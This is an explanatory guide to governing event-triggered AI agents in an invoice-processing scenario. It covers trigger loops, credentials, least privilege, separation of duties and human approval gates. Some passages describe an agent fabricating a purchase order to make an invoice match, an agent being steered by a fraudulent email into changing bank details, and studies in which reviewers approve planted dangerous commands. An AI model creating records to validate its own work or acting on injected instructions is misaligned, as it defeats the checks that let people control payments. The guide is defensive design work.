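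The email's key does not help if the supplier sends the invoice again as a reminder, because the new email has a different key. The company needs a second key that combines the supplier number and the invoice number, and the accounting system should refuse a second payment with the same combination. This key also protects against paying twice when an agent retries after losing a payment confirmation. However, it depends on the model reading the invoice number correctly, whereas the email's key comes directly from the mail system.

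Keys can also block invoices that still need processing. If run A stores its key and then crashes, any later attempt finds the key and ends, and nobody pays the supplier. The table should record whether each run has finished, so that a fixed rule can send any run still open after an hour to a clerk. A corrected invoice with the same number but a different total should also go to a clerk, because it is probably not a duplicate.

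In Microsoft's example of a duplicate check, the model searches a table for duplicate account names. A model is useful here because it may match two spellings of the same company. It cannot replace a key, since two runs that search at the same moment will both find nothing.

### Events out of order and records that have changed

Events don't always arrive in the order they happened. A buyer may place an order at 9:05 and the invoice may arrive at 9:14, but an accounting system that imports new orders only on the hour won't have the order until 10:00. The agent stops because it can't find the order, and by the time a clerk checks, the order is there and there seems to be no reason for the error. Two changes to one record can also arrive in reverse. If someone blocks a supplier by mistake and unblocks it a minute later, an agent that processes the second event first will end up treating the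 supplier as blocked.

A payload also describes the record as it was when the trigger read it. Some triggers only check for events at intervals, and Microsoft tells makers in its to-do exercise that a run may take a few minutes to appear. Approval can take much longer. Suppose an invoice waits from Monday to Wednesday for a manager's approval, and the purchasing department cancels the order on Tuesday. If the workflow still uses Monday's data when the manager approves, it will propose payment for goods the company no longer wants.

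The workflow can handle most of these cases by using the payload only to identify the record, then reading the current version from the system that holds it. It repeats the checks on the supplier, the order and the amounts immediately before it creates the payment proposal. For the blocked supplier, it no longer matters which event comes first, because both runs read the same current record. For the missing order, the workflow also needs to wait, perhaps for an hour, and check again before involving a clerk.

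A record can still change between the last read and the write. Some systems number each version of a record and accept a change only if the number is the same as when the workflow read it. If a connector supports this check, the maker should use it for anything involving money.

### An agent that fires its own trigger

An agent that updates the records it watches can start itself again. In TJL's example, a new incident report starts an agent that writes a suggested solution in the report's notes. Writing the note updates the record, which fires a second trigger set to respond to updates. The agent then adds another suggestion, and the cycle repeats. The record fills with nearly identical notes, and consumption rises suddenly. The problem is older than agents. JJ_in_atlanta, a user on Microsoft's forum, described the same loop when Power Automate was still called Flow, and learned that it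 was the default behaviour.

One remedy is to make the trigger ignore the agent's own changes. Sam, another forum user, solved the problem with a trigger condition that ignores any change last made by the service account, a login that only the automation uses. This works less well for an agent that uses its maker's login, as Copilot Studio's event-triggered agents did in May 2026, because the condition would also ignore corrections the maker typed by hand.

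TJL recommends making the agent's own update turn the trigger condition false. One way is to have the trigger respond only to records assigned to a particular group, and have the agent reassign each record to a group of human staff as it works. ServiceNow logs the reassignment automatically, so the record shows when the agent handed it over. A yes-or-no field that marks the record as processed can also turn the condition false. TJL advises changing this field early in the run so that later updates don't fire the trigger. If the run then fails, the record still looks processed, so the company also needs a way to find unfinished runs. Turning the condition false also prevents two agents from repeatedly triggering each other, which can happen even if each ignores its own changes.

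By default, ServiceNow also lets an agent that keeps updating a record run five times in 15 minutes before restricting it. Five suggested solutions in an incident report are a nuisance, but paying a supplier five times would be a serious loss, so the limit backs up a good filter and doesn't replace it.

The platform's usage alert is slower. Martin Z, another ServiceNow employee, writes in a technical reference that it runs every three hours and flags agents that have used more than 5,000 assists (ServiceNow's billing unit) and at least 50% more than in the previous three hours. By default, it emails only the system administrator. The alert can miss a loop in a small agent, which may never reach 5,000 assists, and it misses a loop that has run at a steady rate for six hours, because usage is no longer increasing.

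### A bulk import that starts thousands of runs

Suppose the invoice company buys a smaller firm and someone copies 6,000 of that firm's old invoices into the folder that the agent watches. Each new file is a valid event, so the trigger fires 6,000 times. At 25 credits a run, this would use 150,000 credits. With two prepaid packs and no credits yet used that month, the company would reach Microsoft's cut-off after 2,500 runs, and the agent would stop processing current invoices too. The smaller firm has probably paid most of the 6,000 already, but the duplicate check would not catch them unless someone had first imported that firm's payment history.

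Rate quotas limit how quickly a flood of events reaches the agent, but they don't filter out the irrelevant ones. With up to ten prepaid packs, Microsoft allows 50 generative messages a minute and 1,000 an hour in each environment. Even if every run counted as one message, 6,000 runs would take six hours, and that day's real invoices would have to share the same quota. Microsoft blocks messages above the quota. In a chat, the user sees a failure notice and can try again, but nobody sees the notice in an unattended run, and the maker should not assume that the platform will repeat the event later.

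The company should therefore set its own limit below the platform's. For autonomous agents, Microsoft recommends queues, batches, trigger filters and controls on retries, since automatic retries add to the traffic that caused the problem. In the invoice process, the trigger could add each invoice to a list, and a scheduled workflow could pass 20 at a time to the agent. If more than 300 invoices arrive in a day, three times the usual number, the workflow should stop and wait for a person's decision. Before a planned import, the simplest approach is to switch off the trigger and add a filter that excludes invoices dated before the agent went live.

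Limits can also leave work undone on an ordinary day. In September 2026, a scheduled trigger in ServiceNow processed only ten records per run by default. A daily run would handle ten of the company's 100 daily invoices, so the backlog would reach 450 after five working days. An administrator can raise the limit, or the maker can schedule more frequent runs.

TJL suggests using a scheduled flow to call the agent for each record, but another default limit allows only 50 such runs in 15 minutes. In TJL's example, a flow submits 60 records and ten remain unprocessed. The invoice company could send four batches of 25 invoices at 20-minute intervals and, at the end of the day, compare the number submitted with the number processed.

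## Choosing the agent's identity and limiting its permissions

The agent must log in on every run before it can do anything outside the platform. When the invoice agent looks up a purchase order, the accounting system checks which account the request comes from and what that account may do. If the account cannot release payments, the agent cannot release one, even if it misreads an invoice or is manipulated by an email. The maker should choose the account before building actions that depend on it.

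### Four ways to give an agent a login

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Name on its actions | When the maker leaves or changes job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker credentials | Whatever the maker's account can reach, through the agent's actions | The maker | The agent fails if the company closes the account, and its access changes with the maker's role |
| End-user credentials | Whatever each user's account can reach, through the agent's actions | The user for whom it runs | The users' logins still work, but the agent needs a new owner |
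| Agent identity | What an administrator has granted to the agent | The agent | The access continues, but someone else must look after the agent |
| Full agent account | What an administrator has granted, what its groups may use and what colleagues share with it | The agent, with its own email address and directory profile | The account continues until an administrator deletes it |

Maker credentials are the maker's own login, which the agent uses to reach other systems. They take no preparation, but the agent's access changes whenever the maker's does. If the accountant who built the invoice agent becomes finance manager and gains the right to release payments, the agent immediately gains it too. If the accountant moves to another department and loses access to supplier records, the agent can no longer process invoices.

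With end-user credentials, each person who uses the agent supplies a login. Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces Microsoft's description of how this would work with triggers. The maker shares the agent, each user configures and enables it, and it then runs in the background on that user's behalf. This would suit an agent that sorts each salesperson's own mail, but it suits the invoice agent badly because the invoices arrive in a shared mailbox. If five clerks each enabled the agent there, every invoice would start five runs, and the company would depend on its unique keys to avoid paying five times.

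An agent identity is the agent's own entry in the organisation's directory. In March 2026, Microsoft gave the example of an agent that can read one SharePoint site and send mail from one mailbox, with permissions an administrator has approved. The agent does not use any employee's account.

However, a Copilot Studio agent can have its own identity and still log in as its maker. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* said in June 2026 that turning on agent identities does not change how an agent authenticates. Outside Teams, its connectors kept using their existing logins. An invoice agent with its own directory entry could therefore still look up purchase orders as the accountant who built it.

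A full agent account gives an agent most of what an employee has, including a mailbox and a Teams presence. Microsoft recommends creating one only if the agent needs to act as a user or reach systems that accept only user accounts. The account has no password and cannot hold a privileged administrator role, but it can join groups and inherit their permissions. This includes dynamic groups, whose members the directory selects by rule. If a rule adds everyone in the accounts department to a group that can release payments, the agent's account may gain that right without anyone deciding to grant it. The ban on administrator roles would not prevent this, because releasing payments is an ordinary finance permission.

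An agent account can also gain access to more information over time. Any employee can forward it an email or upload a file, and Microsoft warns that the agent may later use that content in a response to someone else.

An agent that acts under its own identity may still use information that its user can access. In November 2026, Microsoft began offering some US customers Autopilot, a personal agent that acts under its own identity. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026), during setup Autopilot reads 30 days of emails, meetings, chats and files that its user can access.

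Salesforce and ServiceNow also offer dedicated accounts for agents. In 2025, customer-facing Agentforce agents ran as an "agent user", a user record whose permissions an administrator assigned. ServiceNow let makers run an agent either as an "AI user" or as the person who started it. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced that agents connected from both platforms would also receive an identity in Microsoft's directory, with the rollout due to finish in December. This should make it easier for IT staff to find these agents and revoke their access, but companies will still need to use Salesforce's and ServiceNow's own controls to limit what agents can do with records there.

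The invoice agent would be safest with its own account, with only the permissions this job needs. It doesn't need its own mailbox, because it reads the company's invoice mailbox, and a second address would give strangers another way to send it text. If the platform can't provide a suitable identity, the company can create an ordinary account with few permissions and use it to authorise the connections.

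Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, an undated guide to connecting outside agents, argues against shared service accounts. If all calls run as one identity, the company can't apply each user's permissions or tell who was behind an action. This objection is strong for an assistant that answers many employees. It matters less for the invoice agent, which works for no particular user, provided that no other automation shares its account. However, an ordinary account has a password that someone must protect, whereas nobody at the company can log in with one of Microsoft's agent identities.

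### How other people can use the maker's access

When an agent runs on its maker's credentials, the main risk is that anyone who can use or trigger it may be able to access whatever the maker can. Microsoft warned of this in its May 2026 documentation, and Copilot Studio showed makers a reminder before they published an agent with an event trigger.

Suppose the accountant publishes the invoice agent to a Teams channel so that colleagues can ask which invoices are waiting. The accountant can also see salary payments in the same accounting system. If the agent has a general action for looking up payments, a colleague could ask it what the company paid the head of sales last month. The accounting system would refuse that request from the colleague's own account, but it would give the agent the figure because the agent uses the accountant's account.

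A trigger can also give people outside the company some influence over how an agent uses an employee's access. When a supplier emails the invoice mailbox, the agent runs under the accountant's login, and the email influences what it does. The supplier can't see the results directly, but the agent may pass them on. If it can look up any payment and reply to suppliers, it could send one supplier the prices the company pays another.

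The agent's actions still limit what it can do with its account. An action that accepts a purchase order number and returns one order exposes little else, even if the account has broad permissions, whereas an action that can run any search exposes almost everything the account can read. Reviewers therefore need to assess the agent's actions and its account's permissions together.

A separate account would keep the agent from reading salaries, but other people could still use whatever access the agent has. Microsoft warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can interact with an agent that has its own user identity may receive responses based on the agent's full access. For its own Sales Development Agent, Microsoft filters out unrelated and sensitive deal data before the model responds to a customer. A simpler option for the invoice company is to leave its agent out of every chat channel,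 because the agent's job is to process mail.

End-user credentials would prevent colleagues from using the accountant's access, but an unattended run stops if a tool requires someone to log in. In May 2026, Microsoft therefore told makers to ensure that every action in an autonomous agent had working maker authentication. It added that makers could instruct the agent not to ask users for credentials, but this only stops the request and leaves the tool without a login. A maker whose agent has just failed because it lacked a login will probably fix it by signing in with their own account.

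### What Microsoft changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has been working on alternatives to maker credentials since 2025 but has repeatedly postponed them. In the notice that Ferreira reproduces, Microsoft promised triggers with end-user credentials for June 2, 2025. By July, it had postponed them to August. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* listed the feature again among the updates planned for April to September 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation from May 2026, triggers could still use only the maker's credentials.

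Another notice, republished by the IT company itelio, gave July 30, 2026 as the date for a public preview. In a roadmap entry of July 20 on sharing autonomous agents with end users, Microsoft gave August for the preview and January 2027 for general availability. Even on that schedule, the feature would still be in preview in late 2026, so relying on it for payments would be unwise. Microsoft also said that existing triggers built on Power Automate would continue to work as before, so an agent built in spring 2026 will probably keep using its maker's login until someone changes its trigger.

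Microsoft also developed a switch that lets administrators block maker credentials for all of an agent's tools. Its June 2026 release plan dates the start of the preview to September 3, 2025. Microsoft first announced general availability for September 19, 2025, and then for October 30. A later notice on itelio's site gave the date as August 25, 2026, but on August 12 Microsoft still listed the switch as "in development".

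The switch that blocks maker credentials is off by default, and turning it on could disrupt unattended agents. According to an earlier notice on itelio's site, makers would then be able to select only user authentication, and the platform would ask for a login during the conversation. If an administrator turns on the switch before triggers can use another login, unattended agents may therefore have no working login. Microsoft lets administrators apply the switch to selected environments, so the company could use it for chat agents and exclude the invoice agent's environment.

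Another control detects agents that rely on maker or system credentials and prevents makers from sharing those agents. itelio gave July 24, 2026 as the control's public preview date, and Microsoft scheduled general availability for September in its June plan.

In June 2026, administrators could still opt an environment out of agent identities. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that Microsoft's documentation of July 8 described new Copilot Studio agents as receiving an identity automatically. Agents created before the change keep an older type of directory entry until Microsoft migrates them.

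Moore announced agent accounts in October. On November 11, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) described them as available to "supported" agents, so makers must check whether their agent qualifies.

Because the dates have moved so often, the company should check which credentials its own agent uses. After a test invoice, the maker can see in the accounting system who created the payment proposal. If the accountant's name appears there, the agent is using maker credentials, even if its directory entry suggests otherwise. An administrator can check in the Power Platform admin center whether the switch for blocking maker credentials is available.

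### Owners, sponsors and departures

When an agent has one of the newer identities, Copilot Studio records the agent's owner as its sponsor in the directory. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that a sponsor has fewer permissions than a full owner, which reduces the risk that someone will modify the identity's permissions. Some older agents had no sponsor. IT staff can ask the sponsor about the agent, but the role does not settle who is legally responsible for its actions.

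If the maker is also the sponsor, the company can lose both its contact person and the agent's login when the maker leaves. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that administrators would be able to reassign a shared agent to another licensed user, with the rollout due to finish in late November. The previous owner loses access after a reassignment. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agents*, an undated guide from the consultancy ProArch, advises companies to disable a departing creator's account at first instead of deleting it, so that they can find out what the agent does and where people use it before they reassign it.

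Disabling the maker's account may stop an agent that logs in with it, so the company should set up the replacement login first. Reassigning the agent to a new owner may not be enough, because its connections may still use the old login. The new owner can sign in to each connection with the agent's own account and process a test invoice before IT staff disable the maker's account.

In a security incident, by contrast, the company wants access to end immediately. Salesforce notes that when an outside agent connects to its platform under a user's login, revoking that user's token immediately stops the agent from acting on the user's behalf.

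Deleting the agent from Copilot Studio also removes its identity from Microsoft's directory, but to retire it fully, someone still has to close any account the company created for it in the accounting system.

### Granting only what the task needs

Least privilege means granting only the access that a task needs. Salesforce recommends building an agent's permissions from a documented list of its actions. For each action, the architect works out which records and fields the agent needs and grants access only to those. In Salesforce's example, an AI assistant has to identify a customer and understand their earlier support cases. It gets read access to accounts, contacts and cases, but on cases it can read only the fields relevant to that history. If the architect had copied a service representative's permissions instead, the assistant could also have read sales opportunities, billing data and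 internal notes.

A maker who starts an agent with a new, minimal set of permissions will know why it has each one, though the agent may fail several times in testing before the maker has found every permission it needs. Copying an employee's permissions is tempting because the agent will probably work the first time.

In Copilot Studio, an agent's permissions also depend on how the maker adds a connector. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that an agent with a whole connector may call any operation it offers, while an agent with individually selected actions receives permission only for those. For example, an accounting connector might offer 30 operations, including approving payments and editing suppliers. If the invoice agent needs only three, the maker can select those and leave out the other 27. Some connectors use a general permission instead of separate ones for each action.

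Administrators can inspect these permissions in Microsoft's directory, but as of June 2026 the list did not include custom connectors, tools that call another system's programming interface directly, or servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. An agent with a short list of permissions could therefore have access to many systems.

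The next step is to limit the records and fields available to each action. The invoice agent needs purchase orders but not salary payments. From a supplier's record it needs the tax number, email address and payment terms, but not the bank account number, which the accounting system can add when it makes the payment. Hiding the number also prevents the agent from disclosing it.

Limits on amounts should be set outside the model, in both the workflow and the accounting system. The invoice workflow already sends invoices above $1,000 to a person. The accounting system should separately reject any unapproved proposal above that amount from the agent's account, in case someone changes the workflow by mistake.

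A daily limit protects against a large number of small errors. About 70 of the 100 daily invoices are for $1,000 or less, so the agent should never propose more than $70,000 a day without approval. Most of these invoices will be well below $1,000, so the company can use past totals to set a lower limit.

Salesforce's *From Flows to Decisions*, an undated article for administrators, recommends granting read access before write access and starting with less access than seems necessary. The invoice agent could start with permission to read and match invoices but not to create payment proposals.

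Permissions also need another review whenever someone adds a tool. Microsoft warns that access suited to an agent's first use may become excessive as the agent gains new capabilities or connections. Copilot Studio updates the permissions in the directory when the maker republishes the agent, so republishing is a convenient time to check them. The reviewer can remove any permission that no current action uses.

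### When permitted actions combine badly

Systems usually check permissions one request at a time. The accounting system may allow the agent to edit a supplier and then allow it to draft a payment, without checking whether the same agent should do both. Salesforce warns that because an agent chooses its own tools and their order, it may combine permitted actions in a sequence nobody intended. The number of possible sequences also grows faster than the number of actions. Four actions can form 12 ordered pairs of different actions, and eight can form 56.

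Suppose someone gives the invoice agent permission to update supplier records so that it can correct phone numbers. A fraudster who has seen a real purchase order sends an email that appears to come from the supplier, announcing a new bank account and including a $900 invoice that matches the order. The agent updates the record and drafts the payment. The workflow confirms that the supplier is approved and the order is valid, and the accounting system takes the bank details from the supplier's record, as it should. Using the details on record offers no protection here because the agent has just changed them.

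A similar failure can happen without a fraudster. When an invoice has no purchase order, an agent that can replan may look for another way to finish the task. If it has permission to create purchase orders, it may create one that matches the invoice and then treat the match as evidence that the company ordered the goods.

Accounting departments already limit this risk among employees through separation of duties, which means that no single person controls a whole transaction. One employee might order the goods, another record the invoice and a third release the payment. Fraud then usually requires two people to cooperate, and someone is more likely to notice an honest mistake. An agent should likewise not be able to complete a payment that it prepared or change the information used to check its work.

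An agent that runs on its maker's credentials can undermine the separation between proposing and approving payments. If the accountant who built the agent also approves payments, the agent's proposals are recorded under the accountant's name. A strict accounting system may block these payments because the same user proposed and approved them, but a less strict one may accept them even though no second person has checked them. Giving the agent its own account solves only part of the problem. The accountant can still rewrite the agent's instructions, so someone else should approve its payments.

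Having a second agent approve the first agent's actions would provide less separation of duties than having a second employee approve them. If both agents use the same model and read the same invoice, they may make the same mistake or respond to the same misleading text. If they also share a login, the accounting system cannot distinguish between them.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

The following table applies these limits to the invoice agent, including the workflow that calls the model.

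| Action | Permission | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Allowed | This mailbox only, with no right to delete mail |
| Read purchase orders | Allowed | Supplier, items, quantities, prices and status |
| Read supplier records | Allowed in part | Name, tax number, email address and payment terms |
| Read delivery notes | Allowed | Needed to explain differences between invoices and orders |
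| Record which emails it has processed | Allowed | It can add entries and mark them finished, but not delete them |
| Draft payments | Allowed | Above $1,000 only after a person has approved, and always within the daily limit |
| Message the accounts team | Allowed | One fixed channel |
| Create or change purchase orders | Never | It could make an invoice match by changing the order |
| Add suppliers or change bank details | Never | It could redirect a payment |
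| Approve or release payments | Never | It prepared them |
| Change its own permissions or limits | Never | It could remove the other restrictions |

If an agent must never take an action, its account should lack the permission to do so, because forbidding the action in the agent's instructions is not enough. The maker can test the restriction by giving a test copy of the agent an action for changing bank details and checking that the accounting system rejects it.

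The agent can help the company pay invoices without being able to release payments. The accounting system can pay matched invoices of up to $1,000 in a scheduled run that follows fixed rules and uses an account other than the agent's. Larger invoices also require a person's approval.

Under these restrictions, a clerk still has to update the record when a supplier really changes banks, preferably after calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Letting the agent do this would save a few minutes, but updating the supplier's record would no longer be separate from handling the payment.

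### What administrators can enforce

A maker can change an agent's actions after a review, so some limits should be outside the maker's control. Microsoft recommends that the Power Platform administrator manage environments and connectors while an identity administrator manages agents' access in the directory. Advanced connector policies let the Power Platform administrator block all connectors and actions in an environment except approved ones. These limits still apply if the agent's account later gains more permissions.

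In June 2026, Microsoft said that the platform rechecked connector policies when an agent ran. Microsoft also offered Conditional Access, which can restrict a login by conditions such as network location or risk level. But at the time, Conditional Access worked for agent identities only when the agent ran in Teams. The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, so Conditional Access would probably not have protected it.

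Administrators can also prevent makers from adding any event triggers. Microsoft's *Data policy example*, an undated guide, gives preventing data theft and unwanted consumption as possible reasons. The administrator creates or edits a data policy, chooses the environments it covers and blocks the Microsoft Copilot Studio connector. A maker who tries to add a trigger in one of those environments gets an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator.

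Microsoft lets administrators give makers personal environments for experiments. A company could block triggers in those and allow them in a managed environment, where an agent may run only after someone has reviewed its account and actions. Makers could then try out ideas without creating agents that start by themselves.

Blocking too much may drive makers to tools that IT staff cannot see. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. An accountant who waits too long for approval of a trigger may connect the invoice mailbox to an outside service, which could leave the company with less control than before.

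Microsoft's policies cannot set every limit in the permission table. A connector policy can allow the agent to create a payment proposal, but the accounting system has to hide the bank details and reject proposals above the limit. The maker needs to involve the accounting system's administrator before choosing the connector. If that system cannot restrict an account to drafting payments, the agent should send its proposed payments to a clerk to enter.

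## Placing human approval and escalation

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still make a serious mistake. The invoice agent is allowed to draft payments, and some of its drafts will be wrong. For each permitted action, the maker has to decide whether the agent may act unattended or must stop at an approval gate. Gates take people's time, so they belong where a mistake would be serious and a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing it.

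### Sorting actions by consequence

The quickest way to sort actions is by type. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an undated guide from a software development platform, classifies tools as read, write or delete, and administrators set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny. However, "write" covers both a note on an internal record and an email to a customer.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, an undated AWS guide, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run but trigger a notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

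To decide what human oversight an action needs, the maker can ask whether the company can undo it, how much a mistake could cost and whether its effects reach outside the organisation. A company can correct its own records, but it can't undo an email that a supplier has read. The table applies these questions to the invoice agent's actions, including two supplier emails that the company might add later.

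| Action | Can the company undo it? | Likely cost of a mistake | Does it leave the organisation? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Nothing to undo | Almost none | No | Unattended |
| Add a note explaining a mismatch | Yes | Some of a clerk's time | No | Unattended |
| Draft a payment of $1,000 or less | Until the payment run | Up to $1,000 | When the money goes out | Unattended, within the daily limit |
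| Draft a payment above $1,000 | Until the payment run | Possibly many thousands | When the money goes out | Approval gate |
| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | No | Usually small, but the email could reveal prices | Yes | Approval gate, unless the text is a fixed template |
| Tell a supplier that the company disputes an invoice | No | Delayed deliveries or a lost supplier | Yes | Approval gate |
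| Change a supplier's bank details | Not after a payment | Everything the company owes that supplier | When the money goes out | Never |

The agent is still forbidden to change bank details even if a person approves each change, because a fraudulent request looks the same as a real one on the approver's screen.

Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If the accounting system sends payments at 4 p.m., a clerk has almost seven hours to delete a draft payment created at 9:15 but only five minutes for one created at 3:55. The company could hold every draft until the next day's payment run, which would rarely make a payment late if suppliers allow 30 days. A daily message listing the 70 or so small payments would then reach the accounts team while they could still stop any of them.

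Perhaps few actions need human approval solely because they are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covered 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

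### Which payments are worth reviewing

For payments, the company can calculate where the gate should go. Let *p* be the share of proposals that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss the company can't recover if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of one review. A review saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*d* × *p*).

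Suppose the invoice agent makes an error in 1% of the proposals that get past the fixed rules, and a reviewer catches 80% of these errors. A review takes four minutes, which costs $4 at $60 an hour. On average, review then saves more than it costs only if an uncaught error would lose the company more than $4 / (0.8 × 0.01), or $500. If a wrong payment is usually wrong in full, as with a duplicate, and the company gets half of it back, a $500 loss corresponds to a $1,000 invoice.

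This is why the limit is $1,000. At that limit, people review 600 invoices a month, which takes 40 hours and costs $2,400. Reviewing all 2,000 would take about 133 hours and cost $8,000.

The limit should move when the assumptions change. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, review would be worth its cost only for invoices above $10,000. New suppliers might have an error rate of 5%, because the agent has no track record with their invoices, and then review would be worth its cost above $200. The loss is also smaller when the agent gets only part of the amount wrong, and larger when a mistake leads to a long dispute.

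The formula doesn't work for fraud because a fraudster who learns the limit can send invoices for $950. The company should therefore also review a random sample of invoices at or below the limit. Sampling 5% of these 1,400 invoices adds 70 reviews a month, or less than five hours, and helps the company estimate its real error rate.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate is the assumption that most needs checking. People tend to trust a computer's proposals too much (automation bias), and they stop paying close attention after many similar requests (approval fatigue).

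Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human reviewers. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it asked users to approve commands before running them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with it in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous.

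Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making this automated check the default when it published the results, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. The testers also had little to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs. An accounts clerk who will have to explain a wrong payment may well be more careful, and an invoice is easier to check than a computer command. But even a clerk who caught errors at three times the testers' rate would catch only about 41% of them.

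Among the 600 invoices the invoice company's reviewers check, about six contain an error. The reviewers would find about five of these if they caught 80% of errors, but fewer than one if they caught 13.6%. Review would be worth its cost only for invoices above about $5,900 at the 13.6% catch rate, and only above $16,000 at a 5% catch rate.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Even a perfect reviewer at the invoice company would approve 99% of proposals. The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people examine a proposal more closely when it comes up rarely and covers a whole piece of work, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

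Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study measured how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

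Either way, the finding is little reassurance for event-triggered agents. A programmer who stops approving commands is still at the screen and can interrupt, but if the accounts team stops reading approval requests, nobody is watching the runs.

### Keeping the gate from becoming a formality

An approval step that catches almost no problems could be worse than none, because the company would still pay for 40 hours of review a month, and colleagues who see that someone has approved an invoice may check it less carefully themselves.

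One option is to have fewer gates. The invoice company asks for about 30 approvals a day, and at an error rate of 1% a reviewer would see a faulty proposal only about once every three working days. Thirty is well below the number of requests at which the testers did worst, but if the same manager also approves proposals from four similar agents, the total rises to 150 a day. The maker should therefore check whether a fixed rule could replace a gate before adding it.

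The company can also plant errors, as the research vendor did. Each month it could add 20 false proposals to the queue, such as a duplicate with a slightly different invoice number, and count how many the reviewers reject. The workflow must remove these proposals after the decision so the company can't pay them. At $4 each they cost $80, and they raise the share of faulty proposals from 1% to about 4%, which gives reviewers more reason to look. If reviewers reject 16 of the 20, the catch rate is 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so it makes sense to combine several months of results. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, or they may feel their employer is trying to trap them.

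AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. For an invoice, a fixed rule can also highlight any difference from the purchase order. The agent's reasoning is better placed below the invoice and purchase order, because a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer before they have looked at the figures.

In Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, the approval request shows the manager the employee's name, the amount and the stated reason, but not the receipt or the model's assessment of the claim. The manager could ask the employee for more information, but clicking "Approve" in the request is much easier.

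### Asking for a decision in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio has several ways to involve a person. One is the "request for information" action, which collects facts and which Microsoft describes in an undated announcement of the preview. The maker adds the action to an agent flow, writes a title and message, names the recipients and defines the answers needed, which can be text, numbers, dates, email addresses or yes-or-no choices. When a run reaches the action, the flow pauses and the recipients get a form by email. The flow then continues with the submitted values.

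The invoice company could use this to ask a buyer for a missing order number. It could also have the reviewer of a large invoice type in the total from the original document without seeing the model's reading. A fixed rule would then compare the two numbers. Typing the total takes a few seconds longer than clicking a button, but the reviewer can't do it without opening the invoice.

If several people receive the request, the flow uses only the first response, according to Microsoft's undated reference page *Human in the loop*. This avoids delays when someone is away, but a hasty answer can take effect before a careful one arrives. The maker can also give the request to the agent as a tool, as Microsoft explains in a product update. The request is then sent only when the model calls the tool, so this suits optional questions but not mandatory approvals.

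A multistage approval collects decisions. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* explains how to set one up. The maker adds the action "Run a multistage approval" to a flow and builds a sequence from three kinds of parts:

- In a manual stage, one or more people approve or reject the request. The maker chooses whether the first response decides or everyone must approve.
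- In an AI stage, a model reads the maker's criteria and the documents, then approves or rejects the request and gives its reasons.
- A condition compares a value with a limit and sends the request to another stage or ends the process.

By default, an approval moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends the process. The invoice company needs only a condition for amounts above $1,000 and a manual stage. Microsoft doesn't let makers assign the same person to two stages of one process, and the flow fails if they try. The restriction is inconvenient for small teams but helps with separation of duties.

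Multistage approvals don't support file attachments, so the maker has to put a link to the invoice in the request. A maker who moves the flow to another environment must build the approval again. Microsoft said in September 2025 that it planned to make the feature generally available on October 15, but in March 2026 its documentation still called it a preview and warned against using previews in production.

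Approvals can take days, which is a problem when an agent is waiting for the flow to reply. According to Microsoft's expense exercise, a flow can fail if it takes more than two minutes to reply to the agent, so the exercise has the flow send an empty reply first. Collab365's *Microsoft limits async agent flow callbacks by channel* reports that since June 2026 flows can run longer and return a result later, with full support in Teams but none in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The invoice company avoids the problem because its workflow runs the process and calls the agent only to read and explain.

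Microsoft was also developing a simpler gate for individual tools. A roadmap entry dated September 1, 2026, describes a switch, planned for release that month, that pauses the agent before it uses a chosen tool. A person can then approve the call, approve the tool for the whole session or deny the call. Unlike an instruction, the switch doesn't depend on the model's compliance. But the request appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams, and the invoice agent has no such channel. Session-wide approval would also be a poor choice for payments, since one approval could cover several of them.

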